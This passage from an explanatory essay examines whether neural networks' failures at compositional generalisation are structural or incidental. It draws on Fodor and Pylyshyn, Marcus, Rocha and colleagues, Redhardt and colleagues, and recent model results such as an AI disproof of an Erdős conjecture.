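Sharma and colleagues claim only that these languages are far rarer than ordinary ones. They can't inspect the models' training data, so they don't claim that the languages lie outside the training distribution. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in the four languages tested when it could build and test its own intermediate steps, so the low prompting scores do not measure a fixed limit on what the models could do with unfamiliar languages.

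### Newer models

Models released since these tests have done well in other unfamiliar settings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and that it used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) describes improvements in languages such as COBOL and Fortran, which have less public code available for training than Python. Unlike the esoteric languages, these have great commercial value, so a company has good reason to train on them specifically.

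Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (November 2026) tested 16 models on writing programs for the puzzle game TIS-100. The game's imaginary computer has twelve processors that hold at most 15 lines of code each, so even multiplying two numbers takes some planning. The models received the game's manual but not the leaderboard where players have recorded their best solutions for a decade. They had one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes to find a working program and improve it.

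On 18 of the puzzles, the models found 133 new best trade-offs between speed, number of processors and length of code, including three outright speed records. Within days, players had improved on most of these programs. The models' training data may have included some of the players' older solutions, but a program that beats the best known solutions can't simply be a copy of one.

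## Are the failures structural or incidental?

Some neural networks set speed records in TIS-100, while others fail on a single pair of operations missing from their training data. Researchers disagree about whether such failures are structural, following from how networks represent and learn, or incidental, following from which examples the training data happened to include. This dispute began decades before any of the models discussed so far were built.

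### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known structural argument in 1988, when researchers called neural networks "connectionist" models. They were attacking the idea that the human mind is such a network. Their argument has four steps:

1. People's abilities are systematic. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist with a phrase book can easily know one sentence and not a related one.
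2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The two thoughts about John and the girl share the same parts, and each part means about the same in both.
3. Connectionist networks have no such parts. The unit that stands for one thought has no built-in relation to the unit that stands for the other, so a network can have either ability alone.
4. The mind is therefore not just a connectionist network, although a network might be the hardware on which a system with parts runs.

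If the third step is right, a network that handles "lock door" and "open window" could still fail on "lock window". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that handles all three phrases, but they objected that nothing about networks guarantees this, so systematic behaviour would still need an explanation.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One is that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed, and the other is that people can be less systematic. The first reply has a mathematical basis in Paul Smolensky's work from 1990, which *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) recalls. Smolensky showed how to store symbolic structures in vectors without losing information. For example, a network can store "John loves the girl" partly as a sum of two products, "John" times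 "subject" and "the girl" times "object". If the vectors for "subject" and "object" are at right angles, multiplying the sum by "subject" gives "John" back. This shows that networks can represent parts, but not that training leads them to do so.

The second reply questions the standard of comparison, since people often rely on rough rules of thumb. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* reports that networks trained on many small tasks match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. It also notes that small changes to an input can still change a network's behaviour unexpectedly. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues, by contrast, that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

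### Rules that stop at the training space

Unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus (1998) trained networks, and in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* he traced one kind of failure to the way networks learn.

In the main experiment, Marcus trained a network to copy strings of ten binary digits. It learned to do this when trained on all 1,024 possible strings. When it was trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and then given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not change this result.

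The explanation lies in the rule that adjusts each connection between two units:

change = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The training numbers are all even, so the last input digit is always 0 and the connections from it never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so the connections to that output learn to produce 0. What the other nine outputs learn about copying does not affect those connections, so training on more even numbers would not help. For the same reason, Marcus argues, a network of this kind that had learned "a rose is a rose" with 999 different nouns would still fail on the thousandth.

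The network learned the copying rule when trained on the full set of strings, so it could represent the rule. Marcus therefore presents his argument as being about learning, not representation. He also accepts that the network's answer is a reasonable inference, because a last digit of 0 fits every example. People answer 1 because they expect a general rule such as copying.

The argument covers only inputs outside what Marcus calls the training space. An input lies inside this space if each of its feature values appeared in some training example, even if the combination is new. If each word is a separate feature, "lock window" lies inside the space and "lock skylight" outside it. Marcus leaves open how well networks generalise inside the space, noting that this depends on details such as the number of hidden units. The argument therefore does not show that networks must fail on gaps.

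The mechanism Marcus identified can still contribute to such failures, because connections trained separately do not share what they learn. In the two-step lookups, a transformer's upper layers could not use facts that only its lower layers had learned, and sharing parameters between layers largely fixed this. Transformers already share parameters across positions, so what they learn about copying a word in one place can help them copy it elsewhere. The networks Marcus tested did not share parameters between digits.

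### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues make the broader claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes the mechanism that generated the data exactly. "Exactly" means that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism for every permitted input, apart from rounding. They call this criterion exactness at inference because it concerns what the model computes when it answers, regardless of how it learned to do so.

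Rocha and colleagues' main example is a network trained on x² for x from −3 to 3. Its units replace negative numbers with zero, so it can only produce straight lines joined at corners. Training places the corners so that the lines follow the curve. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error within this range fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

There is no training data beyond 3 to make the network add another corner, so its last line continues indefinitely. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network predicts roughly 6x − 9 beyond that point.

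| x | Correct value | Straight-line continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |

The error is (x − 3)², so it grows faster and faster. Networks of the smoother units common in transformers have the same problem. At x = 200, one returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

For comparison, Rocha and colleagues use |x|, the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. A network trained on a range that includes zero can learn both lines and continue them with almost no error at any distance beyond that range. They argue that success depends on whether the network can represent the function exactly. If the failure on x² came from too little data or too small a network, failures would be similar across functions. The training data must also identify the right function. A network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth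 sawtooth pattern will not continue it correctly, even though it can represent the whole pattern.

This is convincing for curves that continue beyond the training range. But both words in "lock window" appear in training, and no quantity goes outside its range. The network can represent the correct rule exactly, because translating each word separately only requires connecting each input word to its code, but the five training commands do not determine that rule. So by Rocha and colleagues' conditions, the problem here is the data, not what the network can represent. Their criterion applies more directly to larger graphs and longer strings, where degrees and totals can exceed those in training.

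They also argue that approximations fail when chained. If each of 20 steps doubles the error it inherits and adds 0.0001, the total error can reach about 105. A model can avoid this by writing a symbol after each step, because internal errors too small to change the symbol are not carried forward. The transformer that ran long MicroPy programs without a mistake worked this way, although it was a fitted network.

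### The claims about language models

Rocha and colleagues apply their view to large language models, which they say "learn what logic looks like" instead of its rules. One of their two main reasons is that a model that stores a separate vector for each place cannot work out that Kyoto is in Asia if it has no vector for Kyoto. The other is that studies have found that accuracy drops sharply on puzzles with invented nouns and on reworded mathematics problems.

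The first reason applies only weakly to language models. They break unfamiliar names into familiar word fragments, so they have vectors for any name, and a prompt can supply the facts about it. Rocha and colleagues limit this part of their argument to models that represent each item by parameters fitted to that item. They also discuss a network with an external memory that applied learned rules to new items almost perfectly, and they attribute its success to the necessary structure its designers had built in.

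The second reason rests largely on studies of older models, including those by Dziri and others (2023) and Mirzadeh and others (2025). Current models do well in some settings designed to be unfamiliar, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. This success is hard to explain if models can only imitate the appearance of reasoning.

Rocha and colleagues can reply that their criterion allows a network to search for a program as long as something else runs it exactly. They cite a comparison of two kinds of model with the same architecture, trained on the same puzzles. The models that wrote Python programs did better on precise calculation and on combining several concepts, while those that predicted the answer directly did better on less precise visual patterns. The agents that used Python to write Brainfuck also fit this account. But if a language model can write the program and call the interpreter itself,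 the limit applies only to the network, not to the system people use.

Rocha and colleagues also say that high accuracy would not refute their view. One result they say would count against it is a fitted model that agrees exactly with a mechanism it cannot represent as straight pieces, on test inputs chosen to make it fail. This standard is much stricter than most users need, since a model that gives the right answer in 99.9% of unfamiliar cases would fail it. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved exactness to be necessary, and present the criterion as the best explanation of a pattern of successes and failures.

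### The argument from scale and coverage

Redhardt and colleagues argue that many failures are incidental. They tested whether an ordinary network, with no special machinery for combining parts, would learn to combine them given enough data and parameters. They used artificial tasks to control exactly which combinations the network was trained on.

Each task combines several modules into a small network that the model has to imitate. Each module has a strength between 0.5 and 1, and a description tells the model which task to perform. For tasks with up to three of 16 modules, the researchers tried six kinds of description, including a plain list of strengths, a sentence and a set of worked examples. A large enough model made accurate predictions on unseen combinations with all six. Results were similar in a grid world, where each task combined several rewards and the model had to learn the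 best actions.

The number of possible tasks grows much faster than the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32. A network that memorised every combination would have to grow at a similar rate. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can instead approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In their experiments, the number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

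The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, which become relatively simpler as the number of combinations grows. They found some evidence of such a solution inside the networks. When a network handled new combinations well, a simple linear formula could identify the modules from its internal activity. When a network failed on new combinations, the formula often failed too, even if the network had received a plain list of the modules.

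These results challenge the idea that networks need an exact mechanism, because the models' predictions on unseen tasks were very accurate but approximate. Approximation probably works here because every strength and input stays within the range seen in training, and only the combination is new. In the x² example, the range changes instead.

The conclusion depends on the coverage conditions described earlier, including that no group of modules may appear only with each other. The researchers prove that when a group is isolated in this way, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data. As a simpler example, suppose each task adds two unknown numbers, and the training data contain only A + B = 5 and C + D = 7. Setting A, B, C and D to 2, 3, 3 and 4 fits these data and gives A + D = 6, but 4, 1, 3 and 4 also fit and give A + D = 8. Adding the fact B + C = 6 links the two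 groups, so A + D must be 5 − 6 + 7 = 6.

The study's title changed from *Scale leads to compositional generalization* to *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* in the later version, which reflects these conditions. Uselis and colleagues likewise found that variety mattered more than the number of images. Redhardt and colleagues note that nobody knows the true parts of most real data, which makes it hard to check whether a real training set meets the conditions.

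*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports similar evidence from a simulated robot. The robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and trained on a third of the possible combinations. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it carried out only 29%, although it still did well on the trained commands. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the number of training commands from 60 to 16, so the drop could be due to less variety, fewer commands or both.

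### Is the need for coverage itself the limitation?

A defender of the structural view can argue that all these results confirm it. A network that works only when its training data cover the task well enough still depends on familiar examples. People seem to need far fewer examples. Someone who knows "run twice" can understand "jump twice" after hearing "jump" only once.

However, every learner needs some coverage. No person or model can work out A + D from A + B and C + D alone. It is more useful to compare the amount of data a model needs with the smallest amount that would determine the answer under reasonable assumptions.

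That minimum can be surprisingly small. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, but 999 well-chosen pairs are enough to link them all in a single chain. If the effects of the items simply add up and a few further values are known, the rest of the table can be calculated. Networks trained from scratch usually need much more. The image networks, for example, approached this additive form only after training on about three quarters of the combinations, although in theory two per value are enough.

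Part of the excess may be sensible caution. In the two-step lookups, two pairs of symbols that agreed in just one context had only about a 50% chance of being interchangeable, so a careful learner would also wait for more evidence. The rest of the excess is a weakness of the model or its training. People also bring years of experience to a new word, so it is hard to compare them fairly with a network trained from random parameters.

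### Three meanings of "structural"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "structural" for three different things.

One cause of failure is an expressive limit, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters gives the right answers. A standard graph network cannot distinguish a ring of six people from two rings of three, and a network whose output is made of straight-line pieces cannot keep matching x² as x grows. More training examples can't remove such a limit, but a different architecture can, and sometimes a larger version of the same one can too. For instance, a network with more layers can collect information from further away.

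Some failures come from a learning bias. The model can represent the right rule, but training finds a different one that also fits the data. Examples include Marcus's copying network and the transformers that could in principle apply substitutions in any order but learned only the sequences they had seen. Whether training finds the right rule may depend on the variety of the data, which parameters the model shares, or the random starting point.

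The third is missing information, which affects every learner. In the two-step lookups, for example, the table entries were random, so no learner could work out the ones left out of training. Path ambiguity, which Chang and colleagues call a "structural barrier", is at least partly of this kind. By contrast, the training data for Pruthi and colleagues' letter substitutions contained enough information to work out unseen pairs, so the failure of models trained only on final answers points to a learning bias.

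Whether information is missing from the training data depends on what a learner may assume. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a small region of the function sin(x² + y²), which repeats as x² + y² grows, and tested them on points further out. Because of the repetition, the training region contained the answers for 56.3% of these points, provided that the learner had or found the formula. A search through formulas found the formula and was correct on these points to within rounding. Six neural networks had an average error of about 4.4, although the function only takes values between −1 and 1.

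The search had an advantage because its list of permitted operations included sine. When the researchers removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula. The result therefore shows the value of the right assumption, which a network's designer can also supply through the architecture.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made two claims, one about what networks can represent and another that nothing in networks ensures systematic behaviour. Smolensky's construction answers the first claim but not the second, which concerns what training finds. Marcus's argument is about learning, while the x² example shows a limit on what a network can represent. Redhardt and colleagues show that, with enough variety and scale, training can overcome its bias on some tasks. Their result does not contradict the x² example, because they tested a different kind of generalisation.

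### What the mathematical results rule out

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. This result is hard to reconcile with the strictest possible structural view, that a network can only repeat combinations it has already seen. The conjecture concerns the unit distance problem, which asks for the largest number of pairs, among a given number of points in a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of better arrangements, though it did not settle what the maximum is.

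The usual reply is that the model built the proof from familiar steps. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were not new, although their use on this problem seems to have been. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman suggested that AI systems have an advantage because they can explore difficult approaches for longer than people can.

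This reply is reasonable if the question is whether AI can invent new mathematical concepts. It does little to defend the claim that AI is strictly limited in combining familiar parts, because using old tools on a new problem is a new combination. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Imitating the style of proofs would not have been enough, because a proof depends on every step being right.

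The result is consistent with local coverage being important. Each step may have resembled something in the training data even though the whole proof did not, just as a model can connect storms to late buses through the closed bridge. Outsiders can't check this in detail because they don't know what was in the training data. Smithsonian Magazine also notes that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output.

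One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A mathematician can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that works, but a system that controls a house's locks has to be right the first time. The disproof therefore rules out a strict limit on new combinations, but models may still tend to get many of them wrong.

### Four tests

Researchers could make the dispute more concrete by running four tests on each failure. The table shows the expected results for each of the three causes.

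| Cause | Add the missing examples | Use a larger model on the same data | Use another architecture on the same data | Check similar gaps after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive limit | Fails, or memorises them | Helps only if size sets the limit | Can succeed | Stay open |
| Learning bias | Succeeds on them | May help | Can succeed | Often stay open |
| Missing information | Succeeds on them | Does not help | Needs extra assumptions | Depends on the task |

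The easiest test is to add the missing examples to the training data. If the model still cannot fit them, it may have an expressive limit. If it can, researchers should test it on new inputs with the same local structure, because it may have memorised the additions. Many gap failures disappear at this stage, as they did in the DataAlchemy experiments, but this alone can't distinguish a learning bias from missing information.

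Testing the effect of scale requires training a larger model on the same examples. Comparing commercial models of different sizes isn't enough, because the larger ones may also have seen more text, including the missing combinations. The results so far are mixed. Larger networks did better in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, but a roughly twentyfold increase in size barely changed how much data Chang and colleagues' two-step lookups required. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of semantic parsing in which the effect of size depended on how the model learned the task. With further training on the task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Performance did improve with size when models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still did better.

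If one network succeeds where another fails on the same examples, missing information can't fully explain the failure. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes networks made of sparsely connected modules, which need fewer examples when their division into modules matches the task. On some controlled tests, a constant number of examples was enough even when the inputs had many dimensions. But a designer who chooses the right division adds information, so this success doesn't show that an ordinary network should have learned the task from the data alone. Failures by two architectures don't prove that the data were insufficient either. KataGo's convolutional network and the vision transformer both misjudged circular groups, but they also shared a training method, self-play.

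The final test is to repair one gap and see whether similar gaps close too. When Bogin and colleagues kept half of a group of similar program pairs in the training data, accuracy on the other half largely recovered. But a Go program trained against one circular attack remained vulnerable to slightly different ones. If a model needs examples of every new combination even though the parts behave regularly, it has a learning bias. Any learner would need those examples if the parts followed no regular pattern, as in a random table.

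A stronger version would count how many examples of each new part the model needs as the training data become more varied. In the house example, one could run the earlier skylight test on a model that has learned ten objects with all their verbs, then on one that has learned a hundred. If the second model handles "lock skylight" after seeing only "open skylight", the original failure was incidental. Moisio and colleagues' experiments with SCAN come close to this design. In them, a single short command with a new verb or pattern was usually enough, but only when the training set had many similar items.
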